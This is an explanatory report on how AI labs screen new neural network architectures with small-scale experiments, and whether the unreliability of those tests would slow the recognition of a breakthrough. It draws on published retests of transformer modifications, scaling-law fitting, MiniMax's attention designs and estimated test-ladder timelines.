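# Whether unreliable small-scale tests would delay recognition of a breakthrough AI architecture

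## How labs test new architectures, and why that bears on sudden jumps

Companies that build large AI models, usually called labs, keep looking for better neural network architectures. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its architecture determines which operations it performs and how its layers connect. Nearly all leading language models use a variant of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017.

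Labs cannot afford to test every proposed improvement at full size, so they first try each one on small, cheap models and use the results to decide whether a larger test is worth the money. The results of this small-scale screening are often wrong. This unreliability matters for forecasting because a much better architecture could in principle raise the abilities of AI models very quickly, and how quickly depends partly on how labs come to trust it. People disagree about whether unreliable small tests would make the gains from such a breakthrough arrive more gradually, make little difference, or hide the breakthrough until someone adopts it all at once.

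### Training runs and compute

A training run starts from random parameters. For a language model, the computer feeds in a stretch of text, has the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the right answer likelier. It then repeats this with fresh text many thousands of times. The arithmetic this takes is the run's compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard rule

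C = 6 × p × d

where p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained transformers with 1.2 billion parameters on about 23 billion tokens. Each run used roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP according to the rule, and took about 16 hours on eight AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some three million times as much as one of these runs.

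### Loss and scaling laws

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit for that token, and a probability of one quarter gives 2 bits.

As compute grows, loss falls in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it as

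L(C) = aCᵇ + c

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute rises. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable, as OpenAI researchers explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

The formula in C follows from a more detailed one, in which parameters and data have separate terms:

L(p, d) = c + A/pᵅ + B/dᵝ

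A compute budget fixes the product of p and d, and the lab picks the split with the lowest loss. At that split, both terms fall as the same power of compute, with exponent −αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3 (round numbers, but not far from published fits), parameters and data should each grow as the square root of compute, and b is −0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 29%, and a hundred times halves it.

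OpenAI fitted a scaling curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But every model in the fit used the same method as GPT-4, so the curve showed only how one known design would perform with more compute. A new architecture has its own curve, which the lab has to fit from scratch.

Small differences in the fit can then decide which design is predicted to do better at large scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. Putting them before each block worked better across the sizes they trained, from 4 million to 134 million parameters. But when they let each design have its own irreducible loss, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and the other placement came out ahead. When they assumed one irreducible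 loss for both, the curves did not cross, and putting the layers before each block stayed ahead.

Loss is also only a stand-in for ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss, trained on the same data, have equal abilities whatever their architecture. Zhao and colleagues report that one altered form of attention, the operation by which a transformer relates tokens to one another, raised loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 16 percentage points. This result fits poorly with the earlier evidence but doesn't strictly refute it, because the losses were not equal. Still, a lab that looked only at loss would have thought the altered design nearly as good as the original.

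### What a small test can get wrong

Labs test new architectures on small models first because large training runs are expensive. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute rises with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses about as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues note that experiments, rather than the final training run, already account for most of the cost of developing a model. Labs usually limit this cost with a test ladder, a series of tests at increasing model sizes, each of which a design must pass to reach the next.

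Test results vary by chance even when the architecture stays the same. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmodified 1.2-billion-parameter transformer three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The three models scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853 on the 12 benchmarks. The spread among such repeats is the noise floor, and the team estimates that a claimed gain of less than about 0.005 falls within it.

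A small test gives a false positive when it passes a design that brings no gain at full scale, and a false negative when it fails a design that would. The same team reran some of its designs at 3 billion parameters, which is far smaller than a leading model but can stand in for full scale here. HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalization layers, scored 0.4896 at 1.2 billion, clear of the noise even after correcting for the number of designs tested. At 3 billion, its training broke down within 3,500 steps on each of three seeds. That makes it a false positive under the settings all the designs shared, though other settings might rescue it. A combination called QK-Norm + GeGLU appears to be a false negative. It scored 0.4863 at 1.2 billion, within the noise, so a lab that kept only clear winners would have dropped it. At 3 billion it scored 0.5158, against 0.4989 for the unmodified model,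 and was the best of the ten designs that finished. The exact ranking is unreliable because it rests on one run per design.

Poorly chosen hyperparameters can also produce a false negative. These are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues found that they could not fit a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters per model size, and that they needed 256 to fit one accurately. Small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A new architecture may therefore look bad only because a lab tested it with the old one's settings.

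Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain to measure how much better one design is than another. If a new design reaches some level of performance with 10²¹ FLOP and the old design needs 5 × 10²¹, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure for improvements made after training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) applies it to architectures and writes it as a function of compute, because some gains are scale-dependent, meaning that they change with the amount of compute used.

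### Two kinds of non-transfer

Researchers say that an improvement "does not transfer" when a reported gain fails to reappear. The phrase covers two different events.

In non-transfer across setups, a paper reports a gain, but the gain disappears when another team builds the same design into its own code, with its own data and settings. This happened with Value Residual, a shortcut that carries information from one attention layer to later ones. Its inventors reported an improvement, but in the retest by Zhao and colleagues it scored 0.4846, within noise of the unmodified model's score. In non-transfer across scales, the team, code and settings stay the same, but the gain disappears because the model is bigger. HybridNorm's breakdown at 3 billion parameters is a clear example.

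Many real cases mix the two. AttnRes, a 2026 design from the team behind the Kimi models, changes how each layer uses the output of earlier ones. Its inventors reported benefits in a very large model. In the retest it scored 0.4218 at 1.2 billion parameters, far below the baseline's 0.4829. It could have failed because the second team's version and settings differed, or because the model was too small.

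A lab can cheaply check whether a published result transfers to its own setup by rerunning the test in its own code, but the only sure way to check whether a result holds at a larger scale is to run a larger, more expensive test. A long record of published gains that other teams could not reproduce is therefore good evidence that labs should distrust papers, but much weaker evidence that a lab's own small tests are misleading. People debating breakthroughs often conflate these two claims. Within the single setup used by Zhao and colleagues, all nine modified designs that finished training at 3 billion parameters were on the same side of the baseline at both 1.2 billion and 3 billion, seven above it and two below. However, their ranking changed considerably, and the larger models were only 2.5 times the size of the smaller ones.

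### Why the chips already in place make a jump possible

A capability jump occurs when the best models improve much faster than the preceding trend. Growth in compute rarely causes one, because chips and data centres take time to build. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is fast but steady.

Because an architecture is software, a lab with working code for a design whose compute-equivalent gain is 100 can train it on the chips it already has. The resulting model would match one that the old design would need 100 times as much compute to produce. Users of the online forum LessWrong call this a computing overhang, meaning that new algorithms can suddenly make far better use of existing hardware. The lab probably wouldn't cut its spending in response. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*,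 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that companies put such gains into smarter models and spend as much as before, or more.

Most gains are too small to produce a sudden jump. Amodei says that labs regularly find "compute multipliers" of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and once in a while of about 10. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a twofold gain is worth about five months of growth, a tenfold gain about seventeen months, and a thousandfold gain more than four years. These figures overstate the new design's lead, because the trend it has to beat also includes ordinary improvements, which Amodei guessed cut the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives about twentyfold a year (somewhat too high, as his figure includes some hardware gains). At that rate, a tenfold gain is worth only nine months and a thousandfold gain a little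 over two years. A design that doubled efficiency would not stand out from the trend, and a clear jump would require a gain of about tenfold or more.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes expects a sudden jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts a brain-like kind of AI that needs a thousand times less training compute than language models used in 2022, perhaps no more than one gaming graphics card. It would go from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding human ability in two years at most, in a world that already had enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. His numbers are guesses based on what the brain appears to compute, and he concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are at stake. Testing at successively larger scales would also matter little in his scenario, because if one graphics card is enough for the finished system, an early small experiment is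 already close to full scale.

For less extreme designs, the argument depends on two practical conditions. The new architecture has to run well on chips designed with today's networks in mind, and the lab has to get enough of those chips, either by diverting them from experiments and serving customers or by renting more. Epoch AI points out that the leading labs do not use most of the world's AI compute.

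### Four dates

How sudden a breakthrough looks depends on which moments one compares. Invention is the design's first appearance, in a paper or in a lab's internal work. Recognition comes when a leading lab decides to use the design in a full-scale model, and the recognition delay is the time between the two. The first full-scale training run comes next, followed by the public release.

The gap between training and release can be substantial. By Amodei's account, Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before his essay, so between about January and April 2024, and released it in June 2024. Outsiders usually know the release date and, if there was a paper, the date of invention. The two dates in between are mostly private. Measuring from paper to product will overstate the recognition delay, and a jump may have happened inside a lab months before the public sees it.

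### The three positions

On the gradual view, most reported improvements shrink or vanish in retests or at larger scale, so labs have learned to distrust new designs and to scale up their tests slowly. A breakthrough would then enter leading models in stages, and their abilities would rise without a sudden jump.

On the fast-recognition view, a rich lab can run enough careful tests to quickly tell a real advance from a false one. Unreliable small-scale tests would then delay a breakthrough very little, and a much better architecture could reach a full-scale model soon after its invention.

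On the missed-advance view, a design that would bring a large gain at full scale may fail small-scale tests, so labs drop it or never adopt it. It would go unused until somebody tried it at a larger scale, and labs would then adopt it abruptly.

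## The case that unreliable tests make labs slow to trust a new design

The argument for the gradual view is that most of the gains researchers see in small models are false, and labs know this from experience, so they want to see a new design work at several model sizes before they commit a full-scale training run to it. A real breakthrough has to go through the same tests, so on this view it reaches leading models late and in stages, and their abilities climb without a jump.

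The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Researchers have published evidence on its separate steps, and its central doubt, about how much small experiments can teach, also matters to a different debate. That debate is about whether AI systems that do AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. The answer depends partly on how informative small experiments are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that research labour can hardly replace computing power if progress requires experiments at the scale of the largest models. Extra researchers, human or artificial, would then achieve little without extra chips. If small experiments are informative enough, chips matter less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) leaves the question open because there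 isn't enough data. Both works concern the speed of research as a whole, while the gradual view applies the same doubt to when a lab decides to bet on a single design.

### Retests of published designs

The classic evidence that most gains are false comes from Google. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues asked why the most widely used models had adopted few of the many changes researchers proposed to the transformer in its first three years. They rebuilt more than 40 variants in one codebase and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. All the models trained on the same text, almost all with the same settings. To measure chance variation, they ran every variant five times for the first eighth of training. At that point, the standard model's loss was 2.182, with a standard deviation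 of 0.005 across the five runs.

Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor adjustments, such as a different activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside a layer), or changes that added parameters or slowed the model. The main exceptions were designs that their inventors had developed in the same codebase the team was using.

Narang and colleagues checked whether flaws in their own experiment could explain the results. To check that they had rebuilt the designs correctly, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. The shared settings might also have been unfair to some designs. To see how much tuning could help, the team tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer over and over. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best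 lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the standard model's. The team concluded that gains often depend on details of the code and the task.

The exception for in-house designs is important here because a lab that invents a design and tests it in its own code is in the same position as the inventors whose designs did well. Those inventors may have unknowingly fitted their designs to that code, but even so, the gain was real for anyone who used the code.

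Changes that did well in the small test also had a good record later. Two minor ones, the SwiGLU activation function and RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalization, were part of the standard model by the time Zhao and colleagues ran their retest. Mixture-of-experts layers, which split part of the network into many "experts" and use only a few for each token, also did well. The two versions in the study had 648 million and 1.1 billion parameters but needed only slightly more compute than the standard model. Such layers are now used in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

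Chance can produce a convincing false gain even inside one codebase. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), one version of a new design beat another at 30 successive checkpoints when both were trained at 123 million parameters. Further runs showed that the lead came from the random seed, which was among the best for one version and among the worst for the other. The 30 checkpoints were not independent evidence, because they all came from a single pair of runs.

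### Nineteen changes at 1.2 billion parameters

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent repeated Google's exercise with newer designs and models more than five times as large. They tested 19 changes to the transformer, listed alongside the unmodified version for a total of 20 entries. They chose the changes by hand to cover the main parts of the network, so the tally does not describe the literature as a whole.

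All the models had 24 layers and trained on the same text with the same learning rate, and the team tuned nothing for individual designs. Each model's compute per training step was within 0.13% of the baseline's. Each model's score was its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, which include science questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension.

To compare each score with the noise floor, the team divided its distance from the baseline's mean by the standard deviation of the three baseline runs, 0.0021. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. But even if all 19 changes had no effect, testing them at the usual 5% significance level would give a 62% chance of at least one false positive. The team therefore divided the 5% threshold by 19, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction.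 Two improvements and five harmful changes met the stricter threshold.

The two improvements were HybridNorm, which later broke down at 3 billion parameters, and Softpick, a change to attention. In standard attention, each token spreads a total weight of one over the tokens it can see. Softpick subtracts the average weight from each weight and sets negative results to zero, so the model completely ignores the less relevant tokens. Its inventors had tried it on models of up to 340 million parameters. In the retest, Softpick averaged 0.4919 over three seeds, 0.9 percentage points above the baseline.

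The count of two successes may be too high, because the noise estimate comes from only three runs. A t-test comparing Softpick's three seeds with the baseline's three, which allows for that uncertainty, gives a p-value of 0.0053, above the corrected threshold of about 0.0026. HybridNorm had only one run at this size. On the strictest reading, none of the 19 changes clearly passed.

This supports the claim that a published gain usually fails to reappear in someone else's setup. It is weaker evidence that the changes are useless, because most of the promising ones showed gains of about half a percentage point, and a real gain that small is very hard to establish with three baseline runs and a correction for 19 comparisons.

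### When loss and accuracy disagree

Measuring loss in a small test takes little compute, but a small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found two clear cases, both changes to attention. The first is sigmoid attention, the altered attention mentioned earlier, which scores each visible token separately, without making the weights add up to one. The second is Scalable-Softmax, or SSMax, which multiplies the attention scores by a factor that depends on the length of the text before turning them into weights. Sigmoid attention ended with a loss 2.4% above the baseline's and an average accuracy 16 percentage points below it. For SSMax the figures were 3.0% and 6 points, so ranking the two by loss would have favored the less accurate design. The team suspects that both designs make it harder for the model to concentrate on a particular earlier token, which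 some tasks require.

A lab that watched only loss would have misjudged how much damage both designs did, but it would still have rejected them. Among the designs whose losses the team lists, the best improved on the baseline by only 0.5%, so a 2.4% rise in loss is a clear warning.

Loss is least useful for detecting small gains. When the team retrained the baseline on a different make of chip, the final loss changed by 0.015, although the average accuracy was almost identical. That change is larger than the loss advantage of Softpick or any other improvement on the list, so a lab could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a better design.

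The Google study had the same problem. A variant called transparent attention finished with a loss 2% above the standard model's, but after further training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 17 points lower. Such large misses were occasional. Across all the variants, designs with lower loss tended to do better on the tasks, with a rank correlation (1 would mean identical orderings) of 0.87 for SuperGLUE and 0.69 for a test of factual questions.

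Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, found that the best architecture can also change with model size. They trained ten kinds of architecture at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The plain transformer improved most reliably with scale, though it did not always lead at a given size, and Performer, a design whose attention takes less compute, scaled poorly. A lab that took these results seriously would want to see a new design do well on several kinds of task and at several sizes.

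### What changed at 3 billion parameters

Retests in a new codebase mostly show that changes fail to transfer between setups. To test the effect of scale alone, Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline and 12 of the 19 modified versions at 3 billion parameters, with the same recipe and the same amount of text. Three of the 12 failed to finish training: HybridNorm, SSMax, and a simplified version of hyper-connections, which add parallel paths between layers.

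HybridNorm probably failed because it normalizes the numbers after each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Earlier research had found that this arrangement lets the spread of those numbers grow with depth. The design worked in the smaller model, which had 24 layers, but failed in the larger one, which had 28. Repeating the 1.2-billion-parameter test would probably never have revealed the problem.

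The runs with the other nine changes finished. Sigmoid attention and AttnRes, which had done badly at 1.2 billion parameters, stayed far below the baseline. The other seven stayed above it, and this table shows their gains in percentage points of average accuracy.

| Change | What it does | Gain at 1.2 billion | Gain at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets weak attention weights to zero | 0.93 | 0.95 |
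| QK-Norm | Normalizes the vectors that attention compares | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each block | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ReLU² | Uses a simpler activation function | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some attention heads mask tokens for others | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines QK-Norm with another activation function | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Combines the two | 0.23 | 1.18 |

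The average gain rose from 0.5 points to 1.2. Luck may explain part of that rise, because all seven comparisons use a single baseline run and an unlucky baseline would inflate every gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If scores vary between seeds about as much at 3 billion parameters as at 1.2 billion, the baseline would have to score more than four standard deviations below its expected value to produce even the smallest of the seven gains.

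The order changed much more than the direction. The team reports a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes, and recomputing it from the published scores gives −0.43. With seven designs and mostly one run each, neither figure is close to significant, so the small test could not rank these designs. The three designs that contain QK-Norm took the top three places at 3 billion parameters, after coming second, sixth and seventh at 1.2 billion. QK-Norm may help larger models more, but a pattern spotted afterwards in so few runs is weak evidence.

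Within one setup, small tests predicted fairly well whether a change would help, but they were poor at predicting how much. Six of the seven changes in the table had failed the corrected test at 1.2 billion parameters, so at this step the test's strictness led the lab to reject more good designs than bad ones. The study gives more reason to distrust papers than to distrust scaling up, although such a small increase in size is a poor guide to how a design will behave in a model a hundred times larger.

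These gains are also far smaller than a breakthrough would bring. Going from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters took 2.5 times the compute and raised the baseline's score by 1.6 points. If each further 2.5-fold increase in compute added as much, a design with a compute-equivalent gain of ten would score about 4 points above the baseline, nearly twenty times the standard deviation among seeds. This estimate is crude, since the larger model saw no extra text, but random variation would be very unlikely to produce such a lead. A lab that doubted the result would have to suspect another problem, such as a bug, an unfair comparison, a weakness that the benchmarks miss, or a gain that fades with size.

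### How many tests a sceptical lab needs

Such suspicions are reasonable when real breakthroughs are rare, and a simple calculation shows how much testing they justify. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that one new design in 200 is a real advance, and that a small test passes 80% of real advances and 5% of all other designs. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a design is real by 0.80/0.05, or 16. The odds start at 1 to 199, so after n independent passes they are

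16ⁿ : 199

For a lab that tests 10,000 designs, this works out as follows.

| Tests passed | Real advances left | Other designs left | Chance that a survivor is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| 2 | 32 | 25 | 56% |
| 3 | 26 | 1 | 95% |

A lab that acted on one pass would be wrong more than nine times in ten, even though the test is quite good. Requiring three passes would make the lab confident that a design was real, but only 51% of the real advances would pass all three times. Requiring two passes out of three would keep 90% of the real advances, but only 38% of the designs that passed would be real. These results depend heavily on the share of designs that are real to begin with. If it were one in ten, a design that passed once would have a 64% chance of being real.

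The calculation assumes that each test makes its mistakes independently, which is often untrue. At the extreme, a second test repeats the errors of the first, and the chance that the design is a real advance stays at 7% however many times the lab runs it. In a milder, more realistic case, suppose that 1% of the designs that are not real advances always pass, perhaps because they help only small models, and that the rest pass by luck often enough to keep the overall rate at 5%. Three passes then bring the chance to only about 20%. The third pass adds nothing, because nearly all the false designs that passed the first two tests are ones that always pass.

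Real advances can fail for lasting reasons too. If the same 20% of them fail every small test, then 80% pass three tests, instead of the 51% that would pass if failures were independent, but the rest will fail no matter how often the test is repeated. A lab learns more from a test that could go wrong in a different way, with a larger model, different data or harder tasks. This is the best justification for a test ladder. It also explains why HybridNorm's weakness appeared at the next size up and would probably have stayed hidden in any number of reruns at the old size.

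These checks don't have to take long at small scale. Even at 3 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues needed only about three days for a run, and a lab with enough chips can do many runs at once. If caution delays a breakthrough by many months, most of the delay must come from larger tests, waiting for chips, or the engineering that a new design requires. Better-tuned small tests could shorten the process further.

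### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese AI company MiniMax has given an unusually frank account of a design that did well in small tests and then disappointed. Ordinary attention, also called full attention, compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. MiniMax built its model MiniMax-Text-01 as a hybrid, with linear attention in some layers and full attention in others.

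Haohai Sun, who led the pre-training of the company's later model M2, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025) that small hybrid models looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks everyone used at the time. At a larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts to reach an answer. The team devised new small-scale measures of this weakness, then improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But the team went back to full attention for M2, not knowing whether those measures would predict real performance in an even larger model or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

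Sun adds that harder tasks need far more experimental compute to show a statistically clear difference between two designs. Test results can also go out of date, because architectures respond differently to different data and labs keep changing their data. An experiment run on last month's data mixture might give the opposite result on today's.

For M2, MiniMax also tried a design that needs less computation than full attention. Many of its layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to its recent neighbours. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company trained several versions on hundreds of billions to trillions of additional tokens. At M2's size, the reported version scored 85.6 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, against 85.5 for full attention, and the two tied on a mathematics test. On one task that requires finding words in very long texts,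 full attention scored 90 and the sliding-window version scored 72. With texts a quarter as long, both scored 99. The two models were the same size, so size does not explain the gap, and the standard benchmarks did not reveal it because they did not test the ability that the sliding-window version had lost.

The company kept trying to reduce the compute that attention needs. In its next design, each token attends to only 16 blocks of 128 tokens, which a small extra component selects from the whole text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with full attention in a model with 109 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 3 trillion tokens. By the standard rule for compute, counting only active parameters, each run took about 10²³ FLOP, some 600 times as much as one of Tencent's smaller runs and about a sixteenth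 of the compute used to pre-train M2. The two loss curves were almost indistinguishable, and the scores were close on most benchmarks. The team lists a remaining gap in retrieving information from long texts as a problem to solve.

MiniMax then used the design in M3, which has about 428 billion parameters, four times as many as the test model. MiniMax says M3 uses a twentieth of the previous generation's compute per token on texts of a million tokens. Sun's account appeared in October 2025, and M3 was public by June 2026.

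The gradual view fits part of this history. After a small test misled MiniMax, the company became more suspicious and ran an expensive comparison before it trusted the next design. But it had already put the hybrid into a large model before it found the weakness, so the unreliable tests at first made it too quick to adopt a new design. Its later caution also had practical causes. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic and did not yet work well with standard techniques for serving users cheaply. Even a lab with perfect tests might have waited for better software. M3's sparse attention is also a different design from the hybrid MiniMax dropped, so the eight months between the two announcements do not measure how long the company took to recognize a single breakthrough.

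### Labs that kept the hybrid

Other developers went ahead with the same kind of design. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, notes that within days of MiniMax's explanation, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models released Kimi Linear, a hybrid with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Kimi Linear matched or beat full attention on tests of mathematics and coding after the same further training. Lai and colleagues also classify a 2026 model from Alibaba's Qwen family as a hybrid.

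Torsten Scholak leads a team that builds hybrid models, so he has a stake in the matter, but he acknowledges the limits of comparing Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters, with M2, which has 230 billion. He knew of no published result for such a hybrid at M2's size. He interprets MiniMax's decision as a judgement that the design was not ready for the company's product and software, and he thinks it was the right decision for a model of that size.

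The disagreement weakens the case for a simple link between unreliable tests and slow adoption. Labs facing similar uncertainty can reach different decisions because their products, software and tolerance for risk differ. But Kimi Linear illustrates one way adoption can be gradual. A lab that only partly trusts a new kind of layer can use it in three layers out of four, keep the old kind in the fourth in case the new one falls short, and change the proportion in a later model.

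## The case that well-funded labs can recognize a real advance quickly

The central claim of the fast-recognition view is that doubt about a new design delays a lab only until it has better evidence, which a lab with enough chips can get quickly. The published retests that make small experiments look unreliable mostly used one run per design, one or two model sizes, and settings chosen for the old architecture. An academic group may be unable to do more, but a leading lab can tune each promising design separately, compare designs at several sizes, and then train a fairly large model to check the result.

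Labs keep their methods for recognizing advances largely secret. Their staff have described these methods in outline but given few dates and almost no model sizes. Published research gives better evidence of how much a lab can learn from careful small tests.

### The steps of a test ladder

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is choosing among them on imperfect information. They try an idea at several model sizes and spend much of their time working out why it failed. Some changes that help small models hurt large ones, and nobody can be sure in advance that a trend will hold.

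The lab must first build the candidate architecture into its own code. It then tunes hyperparameters separately for the candidate and for its own current design at several small sizes.

The lab next fits a scaling law to each design's best runs and predicts both losses at a size it has not yet trained. A run at that size checks the prediction. If the gap between the designs is as wide as predicted, the lab has some reason to trust the curves for one more step. If the gap has shrunk, the lab can estimate where it will vanish. For example, if the compute-equivalent gain falls from 4 to 3.2 and then to 2.56 over two tenfold increases in compute, it is shrinking by a fifth each time, and about four more tenfold increases would eliminate it.

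Loss doesn't measure everything that matters, so the lab also has to check whether training stays stable in deeper models and longer runs, how well the model handles a wide range of tasks and long texts, and whether it still does well after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. If a design passes these checks, the lab adds it to the recipe for the main run, along with any other changes that have passed.

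OpenAI seems to have worked roughly this way before releasing GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Three members of the team discussed the preparations in a company video. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), a business column written with AI help, says the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, added new elements one at a time, and checked that each still helped as the scale grew. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts from the video, quotes a team member as saying there were "a number of very large de-risking runs", meaning trial runs to find problems before the real one. The team's main metric was the loss on OpenAI's internal code, which no model had seen in training.

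These checks did not prevent every surprise. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes with quotations, reports that different parts of the work scaled in ways the team had not expected. Testing also continues during the main run. An OpenAI executive told Big Technology that the company often stops its large runs partway, examines them and restarts them, and that it had done this with both GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

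Anthropic's Science of Scaling team does this kind of work. Its head, Ted Moskovitz, said in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026) that the team gives its experimental results to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. He also stressed that controlled experiments are hard to run on systems with so many moving parts. He gave no figures for how large the experiments are, how long they take or how often they mislead.

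### How many weeks the steps take

The times below are rough estimates based on a few published run times and some arithmetic, because no leading lab has disclosed how long it took to test a particular architecture.

| Step | Estimated time | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Build the design into the lab's code | 1–4 weeks | Nothing |
| Tune both designs at small sizes and fit scaling laws | 1–2 weeks | Costs of one research project, but no lab's schedule |
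| Check the prediction at larger sizes | 2–4 weeks | OpenAI's "very large" trial runs, without sizes or durations |
| Test stability, tasks and post-training | 1–4 weeks | Run times for post-training at one research institute |
| Fit the design into the next main run | 1–12 months | About a year of preparation for GPT-4.5 |

The estimate for the larger tests assumes the speed of the Tencent runs in the previous section, about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip per hour. At that speed, 1,000 chips would finish a run of 10²³ FLOP in about three days. A test with a hundredth of the compute of Grok 4 would need 10,000 chips for about 16 days. Newer chips would be faster, but very large clusters lose some time to faults. The time needed to write the code is the least certain. Changing an activation function may take an afternoon, while a new kind of attention may need months of work before it runs fast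 on existing chips.

In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert describes post-training the Tülu 3 models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. About 80% of the experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and finished in less than a day. Most of the rest used 70 billion and took two or three days, and only a handful used the full 405 billion. Lambert found that results carried over extremely well from small to large models. That is encouraging for labs, but these experiments tested ways to train an existing model further without changing its architecture. Lambert also says that switching to a different base model was harder than scaling up.

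The first four steps take roughly 5 to 14 weeks in total, and the last could easily take longer than that. Lambert notes that labs do a few big pre-training runs a year and that improvements have to fit into those. If a lab starts a big run every four months, a design that passes its tests at a random moment will wait two months on average. It may wait much longer if the lab settles on an architecture early. According to Deciphr AI's quotations, the GPT-4.5 team began preparing about a year before the run, and the machine-learning and systems teams worked together on the model's architecture for six to nine months beforehand.

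OpenAI's year of preparation for GPT-4.5 does not mean that it needs a year to recognize a good design. The team was preparing a whole model for a new cluster and had to learn to train across several clusters at once. Much of that work would have been necessary even with GPT-4's architecture unchanged. Still, if a breakthrough appeared halfway through such preparations, the lab would have to choose between changing its plans and leaving the new design for the next model.

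Some labs may go faster by skipping steps. Lambert describes "yolo runs", large runs that a team launches on judgement without the usual supporting evidence, and says that labs prize people who can manage them well. He also warns that leaders sometimes order technical choices that the experiments do not support, though he says such orders do not always fail.

### What better tuning does for small tests

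A short ladder is useful only if results from its smallest models are informative about larger ones. Many researchers had come to doubt that they are, because scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters often turned out wrong. In October 2026, Lourie and colleagues, from Meta and New York University, traced most of these errors to poor tuning.

The team fitted its scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. At each size it tried random combinations of hyperparameters. Trying 4 or 16 combinations per size was too few to reveal a scaling law, 64 revealed a clear one that predicted larger models poorly, and 256 gave an accurate one.

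A scaling law describes the lowest loss each size of model can reach. If a lab finds nearly the best settings at 34 million parameters but misses them badly at 4 million, its curve reflects both model size and luck in the search. A lab that tries a handful of settings, as studies typically do, would see scattered points and might conclude that small models behave irregularly.

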